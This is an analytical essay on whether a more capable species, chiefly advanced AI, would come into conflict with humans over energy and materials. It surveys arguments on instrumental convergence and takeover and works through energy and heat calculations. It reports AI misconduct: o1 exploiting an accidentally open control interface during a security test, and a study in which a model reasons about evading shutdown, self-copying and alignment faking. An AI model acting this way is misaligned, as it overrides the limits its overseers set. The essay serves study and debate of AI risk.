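# Competition for Scarce Resources Between Humans and a More Capable Species as a Cause of Conflict

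## The argument and the terms it uses

Scarcity is one of the oldest explanations of why people fight. Two groups need the same land, water or fuel, there is too little for both, and one tries to take it from the other. Some writers on technology extend this explanation to humans and a more capable species. They argue that because energy and materials are limited, two kinds of intelligent beings that both need them will compete, that the competition will probably become conflict, and that the less capable side will lose. A more capable species here means a population of agents, biological or artificial, that outperforms humans at most of the tasks that decide who controls resources. This definition includes extraterrestrials, but in current writing the species is almost always advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

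The argument has four premises:

1. A more capable species would want ever more resources.
2. Those resources are limited, and they include what humans live on.
3. Competition for them would turn into conflict, and not into division, trade or separation.
4. Human history shows that competition tends to turn into conflict.

Premises 1 and 2 establish only that there would be competition. A species that wanted little, or that lived on things humans have no use for, would not be a rival. The argument depends most on premise 3, the step from competition to conflict, because people compete every day for jobs, houses and customers without fighting. Premise 4 supports premise 3 only indirectly, since it extrapolates from fights between humans to an encounter that has never happened. The definition of "more capable" almost implies that humans would lose, but a side can be better at most tasks and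 still have too much to lose from a particular fight to start it.

### Two villages and one well

A resource is scarce when there is less of it than all parties together would want if it were free. Suppose two villages, Upper and Lower, share a well that yields 100 buckets of water a day. Upper wants 70 buckets and Lower wants 60, for a total of 130, so the water is scarce. Scarcity depends on wants as much as on supply, so if each village wanted only 45 buckets, the same well would provide enough for both.

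A use of a resource is rival if it prevents another party from using the same unit, as when Upper drinks a bucket of water that Lower then can't drink. Knowing how to line a well with stone isn't rival, since Upper can teach Lower the method and still use it. Two parties compete when one party's gain of a resource leaves less for the other, whether or not they fight. Every bucket Upper takes beyond its fortieth comes out of the 60 that Lower wants, and would do so even if neither village knew the other existed.

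Conflict is action by one party meant to defeat, remove or coerce another. Between the two villages, it begins when Upper padlocks the lid or threatens anyone who comes up the path after noon. War is organised, large-scale, violent conflict, which here would mean both villages arming their people and marching.

Displacement is the decline of one party because another takes or alters what it lives on, with or without violence. For example, Upper might dig a deep shaft on its own land. The water table falls, the old well dries up, and over ten years Lower's families move away, leaving Upper with all the water without a fight. If Upper had dug the shaft to drive its neighbours out, the digging would have been conflict. The difference is Upper's purpose, which the people of Lower may have no way of knowing.

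### From Hobbes to Hinton

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave the classic account of how competition leads to conflict. In *Leviathan* (1651), he wrote that two men who desire the same thing, "which nevertheless they cannot both enjoy", become enemies. He named three causes of quarrel: competition, which makes men attack for gain; "diffidence", or distrust, which makes them attack for safety; and glory, which makes them attack for reputation. Distrust can turn a mild rivalry violent, because someone who fears an attack has a reason to strike first. Hobbes also used "war" more broadly than the definition above, to include any period in which people are known to be ready to fight. He compared it to foul weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a single shower. By his definition, the villages are at war as soon as both post armed guards at the well.

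Hobbes assumed that people are close enough in strength and wit that the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others, and so each has the same hope of getting what he wants. This part of his reasoning does not carry over to a more capable species, which by definition is not our equal. If the weaker side has no hope of winning and the stronger has nothing to fear, both have less reason to attack. But Hobbes's way out of war also depends on equality. People give up their claim to everything when others will do the same, partly out of fear of death. A species that humans could not threaten would be under little such pressure.

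Machines came into the story in the nineteenth century. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell quotes Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which opponents of machinery warn that people will end as "the inferior race". He also quotes a 1951 lecture in which Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, expected machines to take control at some stage. In both passages, greater ability is enough for machines to prevail over people, and scarcity plays no part.

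Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the economic argument in his 1999 book *Robot*. It reached many readers through the software engineer Bill Joy, who reprinted its central passage in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). Moravec wrote that species "almost never survive encounters with superior competitors". His example was the marsupials of South America, nearly all of which, he said, vanished within a few thousand years after a land bridge let in northern mammals with slightly better bodies and brains. He argued that robots would do the same to people in a completely free market, where robot industries would bid against one another for "matter, energy, and space" until humans could no longer afford to live. He saw some "breathing room" in governments' power to tax, which could keep people in comfort on the proceeds of robot labour, perhaps for a long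 while.

In this passage, the robots compete among themselves, and the price rise that ruins humans is a side effect. Nobody attacks anybody, so Moravec supports the premises about wants and limits but not the premise that competition becomes conflict. His evidence from the past concerns marsupials rather than human groups.

An earlier essay, *Pigs in Cyberspace* (Moravec, 1992), explains why humans would be outbid. It imagines minds that live as software and trade their work for memory and computing time. Moravec estimated that a human brain would fit into 10<sup>15</sup> bits, and that a human with a simulated body and surroundings would need 10<sup>18</sup>. An AI of equal intelligence could do without the simulated body, so the human might have to pay for about a thousand times as much memory to do the same work. Minds that earn less than their upkeep "shrink and disappear". People could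 reduce their upkeep by giving up the simulated body and then, gradually, their human ways of thinking, but Moravec held that what remained would no longer be human. The figures are guesses, but the argument depends only on a human mind costing more to run than it can earn.

According to the magazine Noema, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, expects superintelligences, meaning AI systems far more intelligent than people, to compete with each other in a survival of the fittest. He expects the system that grabs the most resources to become the smartest, and the competition to reward aggression. For software, those resources would be mainly data centres and the electricity that runs them. Yet in the University of Oxford's *Romanes Lecture* (2024), Hinton said that digital intelligence does not evolve and is immortal, which should make it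 less susceptible to war. The two remarks are consistent only if something like evolution begins later, once many AI systems exist and the less successful ones lose their hardware. Whether that happens depends a good deal on who decides which systems keep running.

Hinton also gives a reason for conflict that has little to do with scarcity. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports his warning that AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people", even if no human intends harm. *Are we creating alien beings?*, Digital Watch's account of one of his talks, identifies the subgoals as power and self-preservation, which could lead AI systems to see humans as obstacles. An AI system competes with people for a scarce resource when they use electricity it wants, but people who might switch it off are a danger to it even when electricity is plentiful.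 A fight over that danger would come from what Hobbes called diffidence. Warnings about AI often fail to separate these two causes of conflict, and only the competition for electricity is relevant to the argument from scarcity.

### What the word "species" gets wrong

Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI* has his phrase "Beings Like Us" in its headline, and Moravec treats robots as another animal population when he compares them with marsupials. Such language is useful because a population of AI systems needs energy and materials, can grow in number, and may have aims that people do not share. The comparison with animals is misleading in other respects.

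Unlike wild animals, AI systems have owners, so a struggle over electricity between "AI" and "humans" might turn out to be a struggle between the humans who own the AI and the rest. In a passage quoted in Joy's essay, Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, imagines a small elite that keeps control of the great systems of machines and no longer needs anyone else's work. In Moravec's scenarios, the word "species" begins to fit only when robots no longer have an owner. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, which Elon University keeps in a database of predictions, he said that robots working in space are no problem while a company on Earth controls them, but that trouble starts when the company goes out of business and leaves behind "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife".

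Another difference is that an AI can be copied, so the word "species" makes the rival sound weaker than it might be. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) reports the point by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that an AI can make many copies of itself almost at once, while a human takes about 20 years to reach adulthood. Digital Watch reports Hinton's related point that copies can share what they learn instantly.

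It is less clear that AI systems would act as one side. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the copies of an AI to work towards a single goal, but Hinton expects rival AIs to struggle against each other. A company's AI system might have more in common with its owner than with a competitor's system.

"Species" also suggests an inherited urge to compete. The discussion notes printed with *Pigs in Cyberspace* record that Moravec assumed machines would have this urge because they originated as products that people designed to dominate markets. His audience asked why practically immortal entities would keep it. The question bears on premise 1, and Moravec's analogy with animals cannot settle it, because animals have the urge for reasons that may not apply to machines.

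Russell's comparison with gorillas avoids some of these difficulties. About ten million years ago, Russell writes, the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the line that led to humans, and gorillas now have no future beyond what humans allow. His "gorilla problem" is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that contains machines of substantially greater intelligence. Gorillas have no say in what humans do with the forest, even though the two species are not at war. The comparison is thus about dependence, and what the stronger side wants determines how bad that dependence is. The comparison also leaves out an advantage that humans have over gorillas, which had no say in the making of humans. Russell himself notes that people have some say over AI, as they would not over visiting aliens.

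Russell goes further on resources. Computing power, algorithms and knowledge help with almost any final goal, so AI researchers call acquiring them a convergent instrumental goal. He writes that because the acquisition would continue without limit, it "seems to create inevitable conflict with humans". But a machine can have knowledge and algorithms without taking them from anyone. Computing power requires chips, land and electricity, so a conflict over resources would have to start there. Russell does not treat the outcome as fixed, however. Gardels, in *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, quotes him as saying that humans and AI might "coexist indefinitely" if designers build in safety from the beginning. Russell adds that most of the people he talks to believe too little time remains to work out how.

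### Four ways a competition can end

| Outcome | At the well | With a more capable species |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | Lower digs its own well, or each village keeps to a fixed share | Machines mine the asteroids and leave the Earth to people |
| Exchange | Lower buys water with grain | Humans trade labour or materials for what they need |
| Displacement without a fight | Upper's shaft dries out the old well, and Lower's families leave | Machines bid up the price of energy until humans cannot pay |
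| War | The villages march on each other | Each side uses organised violence to defeat the other |

Dividing a resource counts as separation here, because each side then keeps to its own part. Premise 3 amounts to the claim that the likely outcome is war or coercion short of war.

Separation is more plausible for machines than for most rivals, since machines need no air and tolerate radiation. In the 1995 interview, the robots leave Earth because space offers cheap energy and minerals with no regulations. But this kind of separation holds only while the stronger side finds the other's share not worth taking, and Moravec did not expect it to last. In another extract that Elon University keeps, the machines in space outstrip those on Earth and are eventually tempted to use the planet for themselves. He doubted that humanity would survive long after that.

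Trade requires the weaker side to have something to sell. According to the notes to *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec once suggested that machines might offer humans a simulated world to live in, in exchange for all the raw materials of the Earth. The humans would then have to support themselves inside the simulation, where he expected them to be outcompeted. Trade could therefore displace humans even if both sides kept the bargain.

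One species can displace another without bearing it ill will. In its account of the book's argument, AI Frontiers notes that most people wish orangutans no harm, yet people destroy their habitat because they want the land. Indifference, or giving no weight to what happens to another party, is enough to cause such damage, and even mild goodwill may not prevent it. In ecology, the competitive exclusion principle describes the extreme case, in which two species limited in the same way by the same resource cannot coexist indefinitely.

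Moravec thought that machines would seldom fight each other, because "fighting wastes energy, and a third entity can eat the pieces" (quoted from Elon University's extract). Political scientists reason similarly when they explain why rivals can usually find some way to divide what they are disputing that both prefer to a fight. This deterrent protects humans less than it protects machines from one another, because an easy victory wastes little. Moravec expected a takeover of the Earth to be "swift and painless".

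The weaker side could also start a war. Villagers who see their well running dry may wreck the new shaft, whatever Upper's reason for digging it. According to AI Frontiers, Yudkowsky and Soares compare a human fight against superintelligence to a game against Stockfish, a chess program stronger than any person. Everyone can predict that Stockfish will win, even though nobody can predict its moves. But chess players cannot divide the board or trade their way out of the game, so the comparison helps predict who would win a fight but not whether one would start.

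## Why a more capable species would want more resources

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that an AI with a harmless goal can still do harm, because certain intermediate aims help with almost any goal. He called these aims "drives", and they include protecting itself, acquiring resources and using them efficiently. For example, a machine that makes paperclips has a reason to acquire more steel if it predicts that more steel will mean more paperclips. This reason does not depend on an urge to compete, which Moravec's audience assumed was necessary when they asked why practically immortal machines would keep competing.

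Greater efficiency does not reduce a machine's demand for resources if its goal has no limit. If a machine that aims to make as many paperclips as possible learns to use half as much steel for each one, every additional tonne of steel lets it make twice as many paperclips as before.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) divided the reasoning into two theses. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal (something an agent wants for its own sake). If that is right, nobody can count on a very intelligent species to want something modest or kind. His instrumental convergence thesis, the idea behind Russell's convergent instrumental goals, is that sufficiently intelligent agents with many different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. Bostrom concluded that the two theses together point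 to dangers in building such agents.

### The model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turned this reasoning into a set of theorems. Its model universe has a finite number of regions, each in some state at every time step. A single agent chooses an action in each region, and what happens there next depends only on the region's state and that action.

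The agent also has a pool of resources, which it divides among the regions. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there. An action may use up resources, return them or produce new ones. Resources can be energy, matter, machines or techniques. The regions affect one another only through this shared pool.

For every state a region could be in, the agent has a number, called a utility, that measures how much it values that state. Its total utility is the sum over the regions:

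U(s) = U<sub>1</sub>(s<sub>1</sub>) + U<sub>2</sub>(s<sub>2</sub>) + … + U<sub>n</sub>(s<sub>n</sub>)

The agent picks the plan its resources permit whose final state has the highest total utility across all regions, or one of them if several tie. It is indifferent to a region if that region's utility is the same in every state, whether any people living there flourish or die.

A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region in which every step gives back at least the resources that went into it, and at least one step produces something new. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which take energy to make but later collect more energy than that.

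Suppose the agent's plan produces nothing in a region it is indifferent to, and the agent has enough idle resources for a cheap lunch there. The paper's lemma is that adding the cheap lunch never lowers the agent's utility. The agent gets the borrowed resources back, so it can still do everything it planned elsewhere. The region ends up in a different state, but the agent is indifferent to that.

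Under the lemma, the agent can use the region but doesn't have to, since a plan that leaves it alone may be equally good. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that every best plan uses the region if the new resources make possible a plan elsewhere that is better than anything the agent could do without them. This holds even if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is greater than the difference in value, to the agent, between the region's best and worst states.

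An example with two regions shows how the conditions work. Suppose the regions are the Moon, where a machine wants to build telescopes, and a valley where people farm. The machine has 100 units of energy, and each telescope takes 10. If it leaves the valley alone, it can build ten telescopes. Covering the valley with solar panels takes 20 units and returns 80. The machine can therefore build eight telescopes, put its last 20 units into panels, and build eight more with the 80 units they return, for a total of 16.

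| What the machine values | Utility if it leaves the valley alone | Utility if it covers the valley | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telescopes, without limit | 10 | 16 | Cover it |
| Telescopes, and an intact valley as much as 4 telescopes | 14 | 16 | Cover it |
| Telescopes, and an intact valley as much as 7 telescopes | 17 | 16 | Leave it alone |
| Telescopes, but no more than 10 | 10 | 10 | Either |

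The farmers are safe if the machine cares enough about them. If it wants only ten telescopes, it has no reason to prefer taking their valley or leaving it alone, so even a slight preference would decide what happens to them. It would spare the valley if it had any wish to leave them in peace, but would take it if a spare telescope were even slightly useful.

In the paper's example, the Bit Universe, energy is the only resource. Each region is a row of cells containing 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into X. It can also spend a unit to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. It wants as many 1s as possible, though it may value 1s in some regions more than in others.

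Suppose the agent's region is 0000, the people's region is 1011, and the agent is indifferent to the people's region. If the agent uses only its own cells, it has to burn two to change the other two, so it ends with two 1s. If it burns the people's four cells instead, it can change all four of its own to 1s. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if the other regions contain at least as many 0s as the people's region has cells, every best plan burns all of the people's cells or all but one.

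An agent that values the people's region also changes it, burning the 0s there or turning them into 1s until at most one 0 is left. People who liked a mixture of 0s and 1s would lose it, because the agent cares about their region but wants something else for it.

### What the model leaves out

The model does not represent anyone fighting back. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that it can handle other agents only by assuming that the main agent can predict what will happen in those agents' regions. Resistance would then appear as a lower return from taking resources. If guarding the panels against the farmers took 60 units of energy, the machine would end up with ten telescopes, as many as if it had stayed away. The theorems apply only where taking a resource yields a net gain after any fight, or yields more than trading for it. Greater capability probably reduces the resources used in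 a fight, but the model does not estimate by how much.

The agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model also finds the best of all possible plans, which no real system can do. They accept that their result may have little bearing on the plans a limited system would find. They argue only that if a perfect planner would strip a region of its resources, a powerful but imperfect one very likely would too, if it could work out how.

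One reader of *Walkthrough of 'Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals'*, an online explanation of the paper, objected to calling instrumental convergence "proven", because a theorem about a toy model doesn't establish how much the result depends on the model's details or how well the model matches reality. But the reader expected many other toy models to give similar results. That expectation seems right for the central step, which is little more than the claim that spare resources don't hurt. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that anyone who finds Omohundro's argument obvious will find their theorems trivial. Their model is useful because it shows which assumptions the conclusion needs. The most questionable of these is that the agent can always use more resources.

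### Wants that run out

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave an extreme example of a harmless goal with ruinous consequences. Benson-Tilsen and Soares report that he speculated that an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, might decide to consume the Earth and build supercomputers to search for a proof. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI, reported that Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic released a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had produced with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

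The proof took far less computing than a planet's resources could provide, so the example was wrong about how much the problem required. This does not refute Minsky's point about incentives, because Claude never had the option of consuming the Earth. An AI that had that option, and could not tell beforehand how hard the problem was, might gather far more resources than it turned out to need.

A machine that wanted to maximise the probability that its proof was correct could always build more computers to check it again. After a successful computer check, more computers would raise that probability only slightly, but in the model a tiny gain is enough reason to build them if the machine is indifferent to what it uses up. A human mathematician stops checking because other things matter more to them than a very small increase in certainty.

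Some goals limit how many resources an agent wants. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, and treats such cases as rare. A more ordinary possibility is an agent that "satisfices", or accepts any plan that is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon proposed in 1956. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that such agents would be safe, because building a second machine that pursues the goal without limit would also count as good enough. But this shows only that a satisficing machine might build a dangerous helper. Most of its many acceptable plans would probably be less trouble.

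Eliezer Yudkowsky's main reply to the hope that AIs will be content with few resources is that companies would keep replacing any that were. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he imagines that OpenAI builds an AI that escapes into the woods with a small solar panel and bothers no one. OpenAI would call it a failure and build another, because an AI that gives up easily cannot solve hard problems and so earns less than one that persists. If OpenAI stopped at the easygoing version, its competitors would still build more persistent ones.

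This is a good reason to expect persistent machines, but a weaker reason to expect machines that want ever more resources. Customers pay for computing time, so they prefer a system that does the job with less of it. A company also doesn't want to pay for electricity that an AI uses for its own purposes. Commercial selection thus favours machines that work hard within a budget, at least while someone can set and enforce that budget.

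### Many values instead of one

Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that a machine with a single overriding goal could not cope with the real world. To remove every obstacle to making paperclips, for example, it would have to consider hurricanes, rust, termites, software bugs and nesting birds, and how the remedies for them interact. Replacing wood with metal prevents termite damage but allows rust. The number of combinations soon exceeds what any physical computer could examine, a difficulty known as the frame problem.

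Heylighen argues that people avoid the problem because their many, partly conflicting values rule out most options before anyone thinks about them. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, have absorbed similar values from human writing. A model asked to design a paperclip factory won't propose human flesh as a raw material, because almost nothing in its training would make that a plausible next step.

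A species can take resources without planning perfectly, so the frame problem, though a strong objection to perfect planning, does not rule this out. Companies and armies cannot list every obstacle either, but they still acquire land and fuel.

Having many values does not guarantee restraint either. Yudkowsky expects training to give an AI perhaps a hundred different wants, and argues that if even one of them can always be served a little better with more energy, the AI will want more energy. Heylighen would answer that the other values hold such a want in check. Whether they do depends on what those values are about. In the valley, a machine that values telescopes, music and chess has three uses for the farmers' sunlight, and none of these values gives it a reason to spare the farmers. Heylighen's best evidence is therefore that language models learn from human writing, in which people matter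 a great deal.

He also argues that language models have no drive of their own to compete for resources. An organism needs food or light to survive, and natural selection shaped its wants around that need. A language model produces text for others, and its goals come from its users. This is true of a system whose owner pays for the electricity, but it would be less true of the ownerless machines Moravec imagined, which had to earn their upkeep or disappear.

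### Useful, pursued and pursued at any cost

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims that go by the name "instrumental convergence". The first is that certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. The third and most demanding is that these agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Thorstad argues that people who warn about AI need the third claim but mostly defend the first.

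Thorstad gives the example of money, which would help with many of his goals. He would still not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Benson-Tilsen and Soares could describe him as valuing an intact bank more than anything he could buy with its money, just as the machine in the third row of the table values the valley more than six extra telescopes. The two sides disagree about how likely a trained machine is to have such values and how strong they would be.

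Those who expect catastrophe answer that training often goes wrong. Thorstad agrees, and gives the example of a simulated agent that was rewarded for seeing as few unwatered tomatoes as possible and put a bucket over its head. But he replies that such cases mostly involve very simple systems, and that none comes close to the indifference a catastrophe would require. When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, it refused to infect everyone with tumours for research. This shows that the model recognised the objection, but it is weaker evidence of what an AI would do if it had laboratories and a goal to reach.

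Other researchers have tried to avoid the question of training by counting possible goals. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that for most ways of assigning rewards to the states of a simple world, the best policy tends to keep more options open. A machine that is switched off can reach only one state, so most reward assignments favour staying on. The researchers conjectured that such policies would also tend to gather resources at other agents' expense.

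Thorstad tests this reasoning with a variation he calls Dreamland, which replaces the off state with a large network of harmless states where the machine can count sheep but from which it can never return. If the network is large enough, counting states in the same way implies that most reward assignments favour entering it. Either Dreamland is an easy way to pacify machines, or the number of states is a poor guide to what a machine will want. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the view that a sophisticated agent would not be fooled. But if it would treat Dreamland much like being switched off, counting states gives little reason to expect it to resist being switched off either. He adds that having more crimes available to commit does not make his own values more criminal.

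In *Instrumental Convergence?*, J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to ask what follows if an agent's basic desires are random. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds that such an agent may favour keeping its options open, but that removing humans from power could close off options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with. Preferring to keep options open is also different from preferring to make each option as likely as possible to remain. Gallow's argument has less force against the claim that the agent would take fuel or land, since doing so can leave humans alive but short of resources.

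### When more power helps almost any agent

Christian Tarsney, another philosopher, thinks the sceptics have missed something true. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), he defines an agent's power by the set of lotteries, or probability distributions over final outcomes, that it can still bring about from its position. A larger set means more power. To represent ignorance of the agent's goals, he draws them at random without favouring any outcome.

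If one set of options includes everything in another and something more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to choose the larger set. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will take at least a small risk to get it. Money, energy and computing power can extend an agent's options in this way because they raise its chances of achieving whatever goal it has. Tarsney warns that this link between resources and options involves "quite a bit of idealization".

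Most real choices give up some possibilities to gain others, which makes it hard to tell which choice gives an agent more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each.

Suppose an agent faces four equally likely outcomes and can either rule one out or raise the probability of one to 1/2, leaving the others equally likely in both cases. An agent that is easy to please values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0. It gets an average of 1 by ruling out the bad outcome, but only 5/6 by making a good one more likely. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0. It gets an average of 1/3 by ruling out a bad outcome and 1/2 by making the good one more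 likely. The two agents choose differently, and neither is mistaken. Tarsney uses a general version of this case to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals we know nothing about.

Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would tend to seek power, is a better guide to the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would be in the best possible position to achieve its goals, whatever they were, and near-certainty is almost as good. Convergence may be little help in predicting the behaviour of an agent surrounded by rivals, because seeking power would be risky and would rule out other things the agent might want, such as a quiet life.

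Premise 1 therefore depends on the size of the gap in ability. If the more capable species is only somewhat ahead of humans, or consists of many groups that keep one another in check, how much it wants depends on what it values. If one agent could take nearly everything at little risk, most goals would give it a reason to try, unless it could already expect to do very well without trying.

A person can gain power in Tarsney's sense without anyone else losing it. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could decide the toppings, so each has absolute power over the pizza. But energy used by a machine is no longer available to anyone else, even if the machine defers to people.

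### Evidence from trained systems

Yudkowsky's evidence comes from OpenAI's o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. During a security test, o1 had to break into software and retrieve a hidden text, but the software never started because of a fault in the test. The model scanned the network, found a control interface that the testers had left open by mistake, and started a new copy of the software with a command to print the text.

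Yudkowsky thinks this shows that training a system to solve hard problems also trains it to push past obstacles. The episode fits that reading, and o1 did use access that nobody had meant to give it. But it used the access to finish its task, and the account does not describe it gathering anything the task didn't require. A system that seeks only what its task requires will seek a limited amount of resources, though that amount may be large if the task is to cure cancer.

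In a more systematic study, *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested 16 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small language model whose developers released copies from different stages of training. The final stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model earns a reward when a program can confirm its answer to, for example, a mathematics or coding problem. The researchers reasoned that if pursuing goals leads to a desire for power, that desire should appear during this stage.

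Each version responded to the same 76 scenarios, taken from a benchmark for detecting reasoning about evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned with human wishes, and deception. GPT-4o scored every response. The model showed such reasoning in 19 scenarios (25%) before preference training and in 38% afterwards. The rate reached 46% at step 200 of the reinforcement learning that followed, then fell to 12%, or nine scenarios, in the final version. The researchers tested a larger model from the same family only at the beginning and the end, and its rate fell from 36% to 22%.

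These results fit neither side's expectations well. Heylighen expects models that learn from human writing to find unethical continuations highly improbable, yet at its peak this model produced suspect responses in nearly half the scenarios. Some of the scenarios encourage such responses, however. In one, an AI organising a climate conference learns that influential sceptics plan to attend, and the prompt asks about steps "that humans may not immediately notice". Yudkowsky expects more training on hard problems to make a machine more relentless, but the longest-trained version gave the fewest suspect responses. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that a program that checks only whether an answer is correct gives a model little direct reason to gather resources or protect itself.

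The exact percentages are uncertain because a second AI judge agreed with GPT-4o on 69% of responses on average, and on only 55% at the peak. The fall at the end is more certain, because the judges agreed on 88% of the final version's responses. The test recorded what the models wrote, not what they did, and none of its six categories measures the taking of resources. A direct test of premise 1 would give a capable system a task, a fixed budget of computing power and an unguarded supply of more, then count how often it took from that supply.

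## How scarce energy and materials would be, and what sparing humans would cost

Even a species that always wanted more would not be a rival to humans if there were more than enough for everyone. Energy is a good resource for checking whether there is, because obtaining any other resource takes energy, and because we can compare the power of a human body, a power station and a star in watts.

A human body runs on about 100 watts. Yudkowsky's essay on sunlight for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute puts the total for all living people at 0.8 terawatts (TW). Fuel and electricity add much more. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts the world's energy use in 2022 at about 180,000 terawatt-hours, an average of about 20 TW.

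| Flow of energy | Power | Multiple of what human bodies use |
|---|---|---|
| Bodies of 8 billion people | 0.8 TW | 1 |
| All human energy use | 20 TW | 25 |
| Sunlight that Earth absorbs | 120,000 TW | 150,000 |
| The Sun's whole output | 380 trillion TW | about 480 trillion |

People use about one six-thousandth as much energy as Earth absorbs from the Sun, and Earth absorbs about one three-billionth of what the Sun gives off. Energy is limited, but today's use is far below the limit. How long that would remain true depends on how fast energy use grows.

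### How quickly growth reaches the limits

If energy use grows by a fraction g each year, the number of years it takes to grow by a factor F is:

t = ln F / ln(1 + g)

Growing from 20 TW to 120,000 TW is a 6,000-fold increase, or about 12.6 doublings. At 3% growth a year, this would take about 290 years. Machines that built copies of themselves and doubled their total energy use every year would take 13 years.

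| Level of energy use | Doublings from today | Time at 3% a year | Time at one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs | 5.9 | about 140 years | 6 years |
| All the sunlight Earth absorbs | 12.6 | about 290 years | 13 years |
| The Sun's whole output | 44 | about 1,030 years | 44 years |

A species that already used as much energy as Earth absorbs from sunlight would need only about 32 more doublings to use the Sun's whole output, which is three billion times larger. If a species' energy use keeps doubling, even an enormous supply delays scarcity for only a fairly short time.

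Neither growth rate is a forecast. Nobody has built a factory that copies itself without human help, and every doubling needs mines, machinery and somewhere to put them. But the electricity use of AI data centres is already growing quickly from a small base. According to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, data centres built for AI used 50% more electricity in 2025 than the year before, a rate that would double their consumption about every 20 months.

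### Heat harms people before energy runs out

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. A warmer planet radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Suppose that energy from sources other than sunlight equals a fraction f of the sunlight Earth absorbs. The average surface temperature then rises from T to about:

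T × (1 + f)<sup>1/4</sup>

Earth's average surface temperature is about 288 kelvin, or 15 °C. It rises by about 0.7 °C if f is 1%, 7 °C if f is 10%, and 54 °C if f is 100%. These figures leave out feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour in warmer air, which would probably add to the warming.

One per cent of the sunlight Earth absorbs is 1,200 TW, or 60 times what people use now. Humans would therefore suffer from waste heat long before machines ran short of energy. Balbi and Lingam calculate that even growth in energy use of about 1% a year could make a planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years.

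The heat released by human energy use has a small effect today. According to the Environmental Change Institute at the University of Oxford, a study co-authored by its associate director, Tom Harwood, found that over the past 25 years this heat had roughly the same effect as one year of warming from greenhouse gases.

Earth's capacity to lose heat is thus also a scarce resource, and machines could use it up without consuming anything else that people want. For example, enough fusion reactors running on hydrogen from seawater would make farmland too hot for crops, displacing people without a fight.

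Solar panels on the ground add less heat, since the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway, but they cover land and shade whatever grows there. A machine population that kept growing on Earth would therefore interfere with people whichever energy source it used. It would also have its own reason to leave, because computers need cooling and space has far more room for radiators.

### Who competes for electricity now

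Data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 GW. That was about 1.7% of world consumption, which the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* puts at 28,600 TWh. In its report on AI and energy, the agency expected data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reported that by November 2026 the agency's projection under governments' stated policies had reached roughly 1,000 TWh. That would be an average of 114 GW, about a seventh of the power that human bodies use.

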